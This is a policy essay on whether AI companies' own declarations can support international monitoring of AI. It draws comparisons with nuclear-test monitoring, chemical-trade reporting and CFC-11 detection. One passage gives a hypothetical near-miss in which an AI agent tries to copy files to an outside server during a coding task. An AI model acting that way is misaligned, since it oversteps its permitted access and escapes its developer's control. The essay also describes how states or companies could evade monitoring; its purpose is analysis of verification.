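# Reliance on AI companies' own reports in an international monitoring system

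## What a monitoring system would need to know, and who holds the data

Under proposals for international monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI), states would exchange information about the largest AI systems so that each could check whether the others were keeping to agreed rules. The reasoning comes from arms control. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that governments may be unwilling to restrain their own AI developers if they cannot trust rival governments to do the same.

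Private companies hold most of the information such a system would need. A company that trains a large model has records of how many chips it used and for how long, and its staff are often the first to learn that something has gone wrong. An international body would therefore have to rely largely on declarations, which are statements a company makes to an authority about its computing power, training runs or incidents. Governments already use a worldwide network of instruments to watch one another for nuclear explosions, and a system built on declarations would lack that kind of direct measurement.

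### How the nuclear-test network works

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, open for signature since 1996, forbids every nuclear explosion. The treaty has not entered into force, but a preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs the International Monitoring System designed to catch violations. Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, counted 187 signatory states and nine ratifications still to come. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the finished network will have 337 facilities in 89 countries: 321 stations and 16 laboratories.

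| Type of facility | Planned | Certified by end of 2025 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic station | 50 | 45 | Waves in the ground, continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic station | 120 | 110 | Waves in the ground, with data sent on request |
| Hydroacoustic station | 11 | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |
| Infrasound station | 60 | 54 | Very low-frequency sound in the air |
| Radionuclide station | 80 | 73 | Radioactive particles and, at 40 stations, gases |
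| Radionuclide laboratory | 16 | 14 | Samples from the radionuclide stations |

Analysts can work out where and when an explosion took place from seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound readings, but they cannot reliably tell whether it was nuclear. For that they need the radionuclide stations, which sample the air for the products of a nuclear reaction.

The CTBTO's online guide, *International Data Centre*, describes how stations transmit their readings to Vienna by satellite, cellular or ground links. Computers there match signals from different stations and issue event lists one, four and six hours after an event. Human analysts issue a reviewed bulletin within two days. Radionuclide results come later, because the wind may take days or weeks to carry particles to a station. Member states can access all of this material, including the raw readings, and they make the final judgement on a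 suspicious event.

The readings carry digital signatures and satellite timestamps because a government that runs a station might want to alter what it recorded. Draelos, in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key signatures for a network with many members. The station signs with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one, so the members need not share a secret. A valid signature is good evidence that nobody altered a reading after the station signed it, but it does not ensure that the station sends its readings.

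The network can also miss small explosions. Floyd put its detection threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. When reports circulated of possible tests on 22 June 2020 with yields in the hundreds of tonnes, he said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. A small enough explosion could still have escaped it. The treaty provides other means of dealing with smaller explosions, but states can use them only once the treaty is in force.

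### What happened when Russian stations went silent

Host states own and operate the CTBTO's monitoring stations, although the system is under the authority of the organisation's secretariat in Vienna, according to the treaty text reprinted in CTBTO (2023). A host can therefore decide when its stations start sending data and when they stop. Key stations in China started sending data to Vienna only on 1 January 2014, according to the CTBTO's *Chinese monitoring stations now sending data* (2014).

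On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a military test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of the state nuclear company Rosatom. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reported that analysts at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had concluded that Russia was testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. The two nearest radionuclide stations, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting on 10 August. Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped on 13 August, and by then only two of Russia's seven radionuclide stations were sending data. In a CTBTO simulation described by The Fiji Times, the plume reached Dubna and Kirov on 10 and 11 August and Zalesovo on 13 August. The simulation's map did not include Bilibino, which is in the far east of the country.

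Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". By 20 August Peleduy and Bilibino were transmitting again and sending the data from the missing days, according to The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019). On the same day a deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called sending such data "strictly voluntary". The treaty has not entered into force, which leaves room for that position. Mayhew and Höfter note in *Navigating the CTBTO* that some member states regard the whole network as provisional until it does.

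Outside observers could not establish whether Russia had tampered with the stations, but coincidence is a poor explanation. Pollack's *Guest Post* (2019) reports a calculation by the scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, who found it extraordinarily unlikely that five stations would independently stop reporting within days of each other. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat of the Preparatory Commission* (2025) puts the average data availability of particle-sampling stations at 95.53 percent in 2024. If each of seven stations were independently down 4.47 percent of the time, the chance of finding five or more down at a given moment would be about 1 in 290,000. This rough calculation rules out only separate faults. One failure in a shared national link could stop several stations from reporting, which is close to what the Russian officials described, though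 it would not obviously take them down on dates three days apart. Anne Pellegrino, an expert at the James Martin Center in Monterey, told DW that the stations had probably kept recording while Russia withheld the results.

Whatever the cause, staff at the CTBTO in Vienna knew about the gap at once because they had a list of stations and knew what data to expect from each. They follow up every transmission failure, even those caused by rodents chewing through a cable. The dates on which the stations stopped transmitting became evidence when the CTBTO compared them with the path of the plume. If a state shuts off its own stations, those in neighbouring countries keep running and can detect waves from a large explosion across the border. The network detected all six tests declared by North Korea, which has never signed the treaty.

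A missing declaration about AI would not show up as a gap on a screen. If the law requires a company to report only when it has done something reportable, most companies will send nothing most of the time, and an authority that receives nothing cannot tell whether a company had nothing to report or withheld a report.

### Three kinds of data about AI

Proposals for AI agreements differ in what they would restrict, but monitoring them would require much the same facts. The policy goals in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) include locating the computers used for AI and confirming that nobody is using a known set of them for a large training run. States would also want data on incidents involving existing AI systems.

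Compute, or computing power, for AI comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The owner of the chips holds the purchase records and knows where they are. Many developers rent chips instead. The cloud provider then knows how many chips a customer had and for how many hours, while the customer knows what they were used for, so neither has the full record. Outsiders can see a large data centre's buildings and some of its power supply, but they cannot tell from these who is using the chips or for what task.

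**Training runs.** Training sets a model's internal parameters by running the model over large amounts of data. A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it, where each operation is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. It is meant to cover frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the largest scale of the day.

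The developer's own logs contain the figures from which to calculate the total:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. A developer that trains for 90 days on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, performs about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation and about 7.8 × 10^24 at 10 percent. A threshold of 10^25 falls between the two, but an observer who had counted every chip and every day could not tell from those counts which had occurred. Nor could the observer tell whether the chips had been training a model or answering users' questions.

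**Incidents.** An incident is an event in which an AI system caused serious harm or escaped its developer's controls, though the exact definition varies by law. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, an AI agent might try to copy files to an outside server during a coding task and be stopped by an expired password. The only trace would be a few lines in the developer's logs, which someone would have to read and understand. When harm does occur outside the company, the victim or the business that deployed the system may know first. They may not know that an AI system was the cause, and the developer or deployer usually holds the records that could show whether it was.

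Baker and colleagues describe several instruments that could monitor AI: security features in chips that log what the chips do, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure a data centre's power use. In mid-2025 they judged that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies. The devices would also have to sit in or next to the developer's machines, which requires the consent of the developer or its government, whereas a seismic station can record a nuclear test in a country that hasn't agreed to be monitored.

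### Correct and complete

Nuclear inspectors have long worked from declarations, and they distinguish between two properties that matter just as much for AI. A declaration is correct if what it says is true, and complete if it includes everything required. A developer that accurately reports one training run but omits another it was required to report has filed a correct but incomplete declaration.

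The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. For years it concentrated on the material and facilities that states had declared. Then it discovered undeclared material and activities, at undeclared locations, in some of the states under its comprehensive agreements. In 1993 it began a programme to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct, which led in 1997 to a model protocol giving inspectors broader information and access. Completeness proved hard to verify in North Korea, whose declarations did not match the agency's inspection data. The IAEA reported that it could not conclude whether the country's initial report was complete.

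Baker and colleagues divide the AI problem in the same way. Verifiers would have to confirm that the declared uses of large-scale compute were what the developer claimed, and that no undeclared uses existed in known or hidden data centres. An auditor can start checking correctness from the declaration itself, but checking completeness requires comparing it with data that the declaring company does not control. Without that comparison, an authority has little protection against under-reporting, whether the company conceals something, reads the rules narrowly or overlooks something.

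### From the company to the international body

Suppose the developer in the example above has finished its run of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the law requires a declaration. Someone has to use the engineers' logs to add up the compute from the main run, the restarts after hardware faults and any later training, then tell the legal compliance staff that the total has crossed the threshold. If the engineers don't know about the duty to declare, the developer will fail to declare the run without anyone intending to hide it.

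The lawyers then decide what the rule covers, which may include whether training compute counts abandoned experiments or compute used to generate training data with another model. People reading the rule honestly can reach different totals, and a company close to the threshold has a reason to prefer the smaller one. States also interpret rules narrowly. After Nyonoksa, Webb reported, Russia told the IAEA that the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents did not apply because the facility was not one for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The lawyers can also affect when a company reports, by arguing that a run has not ended or that the company does not yet understand an incident well enough to describe it.

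The company sends its declaration to a national authority, the government body that receives companies' declarations and could pass them to an international system. Some states have begun to write reporting duties into law, but a company's duty to report to its own government does not oblige that government to tell anyone else. Officials might classify the declaration, summarise it, or hold it until their own inquiry is over. They might also want to protect a developer that their government regards as a national asset. Other states would therefore see the declaration only after both the company and its government had had a chance to remove information from it. Under the test-ban treaty, states' formal requests and notifications to the organisation also pass through national authorities, but station data go to Vienna by the most direct practicable route, and every member can then examine the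 raw readings.

The staff of the international body would receive a short document, perhaps months after the training run. They could check it for contradictions and question the national authority. Under the test-ban treaty, once in force, a state would have 48 hours to answer another state's request for clarification. But a state may not know to ask about a training run that was left out of the document.

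Fixed filing dates would help somewhat. If every company above a certain size had to file each quarter, even just a signed statement that it had nothing to declare, the international body would have a list of expected senders, much as the operations staff in Vienna have, and could contact any that had not filed. A company could still sign a false statement, and a developer missing from the list would still go unnoticed.

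## Four views on how far company reports can be trusted

With a list of expected senders, an international body could tell who had filed a declaration, but not how far to believe it. Writers on AI governance disagree about how much trust these reports deserve. Some would protect companies that report, in the hope that they will be more candid. Others would compel companies to report and have a government check what they send. A third view is that even a hostile state must be able to test each declaration. A fourth, newer proposal is to start with measurements from outside the developer and send inspectors wherever the figures look odd. These positions overlap, and Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy, co-wrote both the main paper on protected reporting and one of the main papers on testing declarations.

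### Protected reporting

Developers know more about their systems than anyone else, but they have reasons not to share what they know. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) name four. A report may pass trade secrets to competitors, damage the developer's reputation or expose it to lawsuits, and a developer that reports while its rivals do not takes these risks alone. A legal duty to disclose the results of safety tests may also lead a developer to run less rigorous tests. The authority would then receive correct and complete declarations about tests that had found very little.

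Their remedy is to limit who sees each kind of information. Details of training runs, including compute, would go only to government. Reports about risks, incidents and near misses would also go to other developers and independent experts, with the company's name removed if necessary. An incident report would describe the hazardous use but omit the model's architecture, training methods, compute and data. Developers would receive others' reports only if they contributed their own, and they might pay a deposit, returned gradually for taking part in good faith. Where reporting is part of a law, Kolt and colleagues propose a safe harbour, which would protect a company from some penalties if it reported promptly and fully.

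The paper also supports legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and independent auditors to help detect it. A sceptic might have expected more leniency, since Kolt did this work at Google DeepMind, where two of the co-authors also worked. The proposal needs sanctions and auditors because its incentives reward participation more than completeness. A developer that left out its worst incident would still receive everyone else's reports and get its deposit back, unless someone could show the omission. Kolt and colleagues also concede that readers might recognise the developer behind an anonymous report from the evaluations it describes. The small number of frontier developers makes this easier.

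Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, also want a voluntary channel, mainly because a legal duty will miss new kinds of incident that no regulation yet covers, but they do not think a voluntary channel would be enough. Their most striking evidence comes from New York hospitals, which reported 11,028 adverse events under the state's mandatory system between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, a national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received 176 reports from the state. Part of this large gap may come from definitions, since the Joint Commission asked only about events that led to death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. The comparison also does not show whether hospitals under a legal duty would have reported more if they had been protected from liability as well.

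### What the G7's voluntary framework produced

Companies already file reports on AI under a voluntary international scheme. In 2023 the G7 governments drew up a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. Since February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has invited these developers to answer 39 questions about how they follow the code, and has published the answers. The questions deal with risk management and governance rather than amounts of compute. The OECD (2025) listed Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among those that had reported, and concluded that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks.

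In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025. They saw value in the exercise, especially for companies that used it to find gaps in their own procedures, but found the reports hard to compare. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten also covered particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Eight wrote as developers, six wrote as deployers, and the rest took a mixed or different approach. About a third of the reports linked extensively to outside pages, which a company can change or delete after filing.

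The answers were also hard to verify. Organisations described red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Some of the leading model developers wrote at length about their governance but relied heavily on their own published policies and were vague about how these worked in practice. The OECD's favourable conclusion therefore rests on descriptions that a reader could seldom check, partly because many of the questions asked whether an organisation did something but not how.

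Supporters of protected reporting could fairly object that this did not test their idea, because the OECD publishes every report under the company's name, so companies were writing for customers and journalists as well as for governments. The results are more useful as evidence about format. If companies can choose their own scope and need not give numbers, nobody can compare their reports, even if the reports are honest. Bogen and colleagues suspect that some companies would resist a stricter format because it would expose gaps in their practices.

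The OECD (2026) launched a second version in May 2026, with a more structured form and separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anthropic and Google, which both reported in the first round, were not on that initial list, though a company can report without pledging. Organisations must attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. None of the changes announced at the launch adds an independent check of those answers.

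### Trust but verify

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on frontier AI and asked three research leaders for advice on how to govern the technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which resulted from that request, argued for a "trust but verify" approach, in which the law would require companies to publish information about their systems and outsiders would be able to check it.

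Much of their case is historical. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in public the companies emphasised uncertainty. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly treated such projections as uncertain or speculative. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. They use the comparison to make the narrower point that a company can have excellent information and report something else, so an authority cannot assume that a declaration is correct because experts wrote it.

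Bommasani and colleagues argue that even honest developers cannot fully understand a technology as new and complex as AI on their own, and that thousands of outside researchers are willing to help test it. Many companies' terms of service prohibit some of this testing, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for it. Companies had also disclosed little voluntarily. The 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on how much they made public. The average was 31 percent for measures to reduce risk and 15 percent for the effects of models once in use.

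Kolt and colleagues would shield companies from some of the legal consequences of what they report. Bommasani and colleagues take almost the opposite view on liability. They expect disclosure itself to protect careful companies, because a company that can point to independently verified safety practices is better placed if it is sued. Companies with poor practices would be more exposed, which Bommasani and colleagues see as an incentive to improve. The argument is persuasive for information that makes a company look good, but a company has much less reason to volunteer an incident it could have prevented. Kolt and colleagues' concern about lawsuits applies most strongly to such incidents.

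In 2025 California enacted a law that follows this model, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes its division of labour, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can verify their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (John Bailey, AEI, 2026) describes the three states' laws in terms of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, all of which begin with documents the company writes.

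Verification is the less developed half, even by its supporters' account. Singer and colleagues write that California still needs to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating and assessing models and to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also defend the law as a way of producing evidence for later policy, so they do not present it as a finished system. (One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI.)

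Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) outlines a fuller check that the federal government might run. Every quarter, and whenever something material changed, developers would file confidential disclosures on how far they had automated their own AI research. Government examiners would inspect them. Developers would choose some of their verifiers from an accredited list, but the government would assign other audits itself, making it harder for a company to rely only on lenient verifiers. The government would publish aggregate findings every year.

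Under every version of this approach, a company's own government decides whether the company's declaration is good enough. That may satisfy the country's citizens, but another state would have to trust the government as well as the company.

### Declarations as claims to be tested

Arms-control proposals for AI do not assume that governments will trust one another's checks. Baker and colleagues want verification that works even against states determined to hide violations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers how the United States and China might check each other. Under this approach, declarations are useful because they give verifiers specific claims to test.

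Baker and colleagues distinguish between declared and undeclared uses of compute. Checking declared uses tests whether declarations are correct, and looking for undeclared uses tests whether they are complete. For declared uses, verifiers would confirm how the developer produced its models and check that the models, data and code had the properties the rules required, such as a certain result on a safety test. For undeclared uses, they would first account for all the computing done in known AI data centres, then look for hidden ones and for scattered collections of chips large enough to break the rules.

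Checking one side is not much use without checking the other. The developer with 10,000 chips running for 90 days has 21.6 million chip-hours. If it declares a training run that used 12 million and states that another 8 million went on answering users' questions, 1.6 million remain. At 40 percent utilisation, those hours could supply about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, too little for a secret training run of 10^25. But this holds only if the 8 million hours were spent on users. If verifiers cannot confirm that, 9.6 million hours are in doubt, enough for about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Five data centres with 1.6 million spare hours each could also pass 10^25 by pooling them.

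*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting and suggests ways to do it. Data centres would keep a register of what their chips had done. Verifiers would re-run part of the declared work in a data centre that all sides trusted, to see whether it gave the declared results. They could also restrict the data passing in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still send text to users but could not exchange the much larger volumes of data needed to train a model jointly with other groups.

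Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a state that defeated one would still face the other five.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers; some existing chips may need replacing |
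| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data between chips and compare it with declared uses | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much computing the declared uses should add up to | Analysis probably needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
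| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human, cyber and signals intelligence | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

The layers that rely on people could start with relatively little preparation. Cheats could probably get round the hardware layers until researchers have made substantial progress on them, and experts disagree about whether that will happen. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives estimates for hardware-based verification between rival states that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Inspectors could fill part of the gap by counting chips and installing cameras with current technology, if governments let them in.

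The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists, sees self-reporting as one possible starting point while better methods develop, but not as a replacement for outside oversight. It describes a cross-check for large training runs. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training began, and the company supplying the compute would confirm the notification before giving it access to the chips. A developer that gave no notice would get no compute, which is a stronger incentive than a fine it might never have to pay. The check does little to constrain developers that own their chips, because no supplier can refuse them access.

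MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 digest of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, acknowledges that some of these tools would be overkill for domestic regulation, because companies tend to be less adversarial than states and less willing to break the law. The institute believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, which helps explain why it would accept intrusive checks. In an international system, companies and states are hard to separate. A company may under-report on its own or with its government's help, and other states would receive the same false declaration either way.

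The technical layers would help much less with incidents. A power meter can help show whether a training run took place, but an AI agent that misbehaves for ten minutes may not cause any unusual change in power use. Verifiers would have to rely on employees, victims or the developer's own logs.

### Independent measurement first

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose making continuous monitoring the main source of information and using on-site inspections to follow up. They draw on an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties, dating from 1959 to 2015.

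In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked the trucks that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution 47.4 percent of the time, compared with 4.9 percent for bilateral treaties. These inspectors used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

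Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty would need its own inspectorate, supported by a global monitoring network. The network would combine data on electricity grids, semiconductor exports and cloud use with telemetry (automatic readings) that companies supplied voluntarily. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely, and others when a state asked or the data showed an anomaly. An unusual pattern of compute use could trigger an inspection automatically, without any state having to make an accusation. They think this matters because states have tended not to request such inspections when a great power backs the suspect.

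The treaty data support this design less strongly than the percentages suggest, because they measure how often negotiators chose an arrangement, not how often it caught a violation. International institutions may also use more remote monitoring because of what they monitor. A seal can show that somebody has opened a container of nuclear material, but there is no equivalent for a data centre, where the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recognise that deciding whether a capability is dangerous takes judgement, and that the people best able to judge are expensive. Their paper puts inspectors' pay at existing agencies at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers in frontier AI.

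Some of the data would also depend on companies. Cloud providers would supply the data on cloud use, and some of them develop frontier models too. A company could stop its voluntary telemetry just when it had something to hide, much as Russia's radiation stations stopped sending data after the Nyonoksa accident. Grid and export data are harder for a developer to control and could reveal a large undeclared data centre. However, they would not show what its chips were computing and would contain almost nothing about incidents.

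### The facts that divide them

Protected reporting works only if companies notice what they ought to report and would report more if doing so had fewer adverse consequences for them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. The company has not said whether it told the European Union's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. The institute suspects that uncertainty about what the law requires companies to report was partly responsible. It recommends both a broader reading of the legal duty and stronger incentives to report voluntarily, so the case gives some support to both mandatory and protected reporting. If most missing reports concern events that companies never noticed, neither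 approach will produce many of them.

Supporters of "trust but verify" need the law to leave a company worse off for making a false declaration than a true one. A fine deters a company only as far as it expects to be caught, so penalties do little if the authority cannot find omissions. Governments must also be willing to impose penalties. A government that depends on a single national developer for its defence or economy may hesitate, and a foreign state cannot fine the company in its place. If the law is lenient with companies that report incidents, they have less reason to prevent those incidents.

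The arms-control proposals depend more than any others on how closely outsiders can check a declaration. In the example of the 10,000 chips, uncertainty about utilisation alone made the highest possible total four times the lowest, so a developer that declared half its true figure might go unnoticed. If better data narrowed the error to 20 percent, that declaration would stand out. States could then rely on company reports of this kind without trusting the companies, though no comparable improvement is in prospect for reports of incidents.

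Some developers may never send a declaration that anyone could check. The Hiroshima framework accepts reports only from organisations in certain countries, and reporting is voluntary. National laws apply only above certain thresholds and within certain jurisdictions, so a developer may be able to avoid them by training below the threshold or renting chips abroad. This gap is tolerable if the developers that escape reporting are small and far behind the frontier. But if they include a military laboratory or a company in a country that has refused to take part, better reports from other developers will not help, and other states will have to look for the chips themselves.

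## What company-reported data has been worth in other industries

Companies in many industries report on themselves to governments, and occasionally someone finds a way to check those reports. Five such cases come from foam-making, the chemicals trade, factory pollution, driverless cars and aviation. In each, the quality of the data depended on who else could see the same events and on what the reporter stood to lose. These cases cannot show how often companies misreport, because they exclude false reports that nobody could check.

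### Unreported CFC-11 in the atmosphere

Manufacturers used CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, mainly to make insulating foam. Countries agreed under the Montreal Protocol to stop producing it by 2010. Governments report their production to the treaty's secretariat, and they had reported close to zero since 2006.

Atmospheric scientists can check that account because the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere and stays there for decades. They measure its concentration at remote stations and work backwards:

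emissions = change in the amount of gas in the air + amount destroyed in the same period

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, assumed that the gas stays in the atmosphere for an average of 57.5 years. Its concentration would then fall by about 1.7 percent a year if emissions stopped. Between 2002 and 2012 it fell by only 0.85 percent a year because old foam and equipment were still leaking. Scientists expected the decline to speed up as these products ran out of CFC-11, but after 2012 it slowed, to about 0.4 percent a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. Montzka and colleagues calculated that emissions had risen from 54,000 tonnes a year to 67,000, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000.

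They then looked for an innocent explanation. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could account for at most half of the apparent rise. Faster leaks from old products were improbable, because the share escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years. Demolition of old buildings should have released the gas first in the rich countries that used most of it in the 1970s, yet American emissions had fallen. Some factories make CFC-11 as a by-product of other chemicals, but they should make little and capture most of it. The remaining explanation was new production that nobody had reported.

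After 2012, air samples at Mauna Loa in Hawaii that were high in CFC-11 also tended to be high in industrial pollutants from eastern Asia, suggesting that the CFC-11 came from there too. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used frequent readings from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan to narrow down the source. Emissions from eastern mainland China were 7.0 ± 3.0 gigagrams a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Most of the increase in eastern China came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Rigby and colleagues could not locate the source of the rest of the global rise, because few stations elsewhere were close enough to likely sources.

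The readings showed which region the gas came from, but investigators had to go there to find the factories. The New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were using the gas, and the authorities closed some illegal plants, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. Global emissions fell to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, from an average of 69,000 in 2014–2018, Science News reported. NOAA (2021), the American agency that runs the Mauna Loa measurements, attributed 60 ± 30 percent of the decline to eastern China.

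Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* says the scientists' studies and other investigations led to the Chinese crackdown, but the studies may not explain the whole recovery. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) estimate that production in eastern China declined during 2017–2018, and the first paper did not appear until May 2018. By 2019 the region had up to 112 gigagrams more CFC-11 stored in products than before 2013. That is about two years of global emissions at the 2019 rate, and much of it could still leak.

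The Chinese government could have declared zero without lying. Illegal factories do not send in returns, so officials who added up honest returns from every licensed factory would still have arrived at zero. The declaration could therefore be badly incomplete, and only a measurement that covered unknown factories as well as known ones could show what was missing.

### When importers and exporters disagree

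The Chemical Weapons Convention uses another check on company data. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary industrial uses, and the treaty lists these in Schedules 2 and 3. Every member state must declare each year how much of each listed chemical it imported from and exported to every other country, using figures that come from companies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague then compares the importing and exporting countries' declarations.

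According to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), a mismatch occurs when one state declares trade above a set quantity and the other declares none, or when their figures differ by more than that quantity. For Schedule 3 chemicals the quantity is 30 tonnes, so the OPCW does not count small differences. Even so, the two states' declarations do not match for most of the larger transfers. The 2019 figures come from the Stimson Center, and the later ones come from the annual reports OPCW (2023), OPCW (2024) and OPCW (2025).

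| Year of trade | Transfers above the threshold | Transfers with discrepancies | Share | States involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2021 | 831 | 618 | 74% | 94 |
| 2022 | 835 | 592 | 71% | 94 |
| 2023 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

Most transfer discrepancies have mundane causes. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists drafting errors among the most frequent. Officials enter litres instead of kilograms, or write "1,500 tonnes", which means one and a half tonnes in some countries. They mistake one chemical for another, or count the full weight of a mixture when only part of it is on the list. A cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January produces a discrepancy in both years. Discrepancies also arise when goods pass through a free port without the host government knowing, when an exporter names the country of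 transit as the destination, or when a state does not file.

Differences in national reporting rules can make two countries' declarations of the same trade disagree, even when every trader obeys the law. In an example from the OPCW, several traders in one country each export a small amount of a chemical, but the law there requires a trader to report only shipments of a tonne or more. The exporting state declares 1.2 tonnes and the importing state declares 2.6, a gap of 1.4 tonnes.

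The guidance gives no share for each cause, so it doesn't show how many discrepancies, if any, involve a state hiding a shipment. Because the rate is so high, an inspector with hundreds of discrepancies to follow up would also learn very little from the fact that a particular transfer was among them. If nearly all of these transfers are honest, an honest transfer has about a 70 percent chance of producing a mismatch, and a dishonest one has at most a 100 percent chance. Finding a mismatch therefore raises the odds of concealment by a factor of at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4.

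Records agree much better for Schedule 1, which covers nerve agents and other chemicals with few peaceful uses. Both the sending and the receiving state must notify the OPCW before each transfer. For trade in 2021 to 2023, both sides notified and declared 56 of 62 transfers. With a failure rate of about 10 percent, a mismatch could raise the odds of concealment up to tenfold. The two rates are not strictly comparable, since the Schedule 1 figure shows whether both states declared a transfer, not whether their quantities agreed. There are also far fewer transfers to track. But it must help that officials handle each shipment separately, while the people involved still remember it, instead of reconstructing a year's trade from customs records.

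Inspections find similar clerical weaknesses. In 2024 the OPCW carried out 200 inspections at industrial sites and recorded no uncertainties about compliance, but in 108 of the inspections it recommended that declarations include further information. Errors in declarations led to three more visits, to plants that were not subject to inspection.

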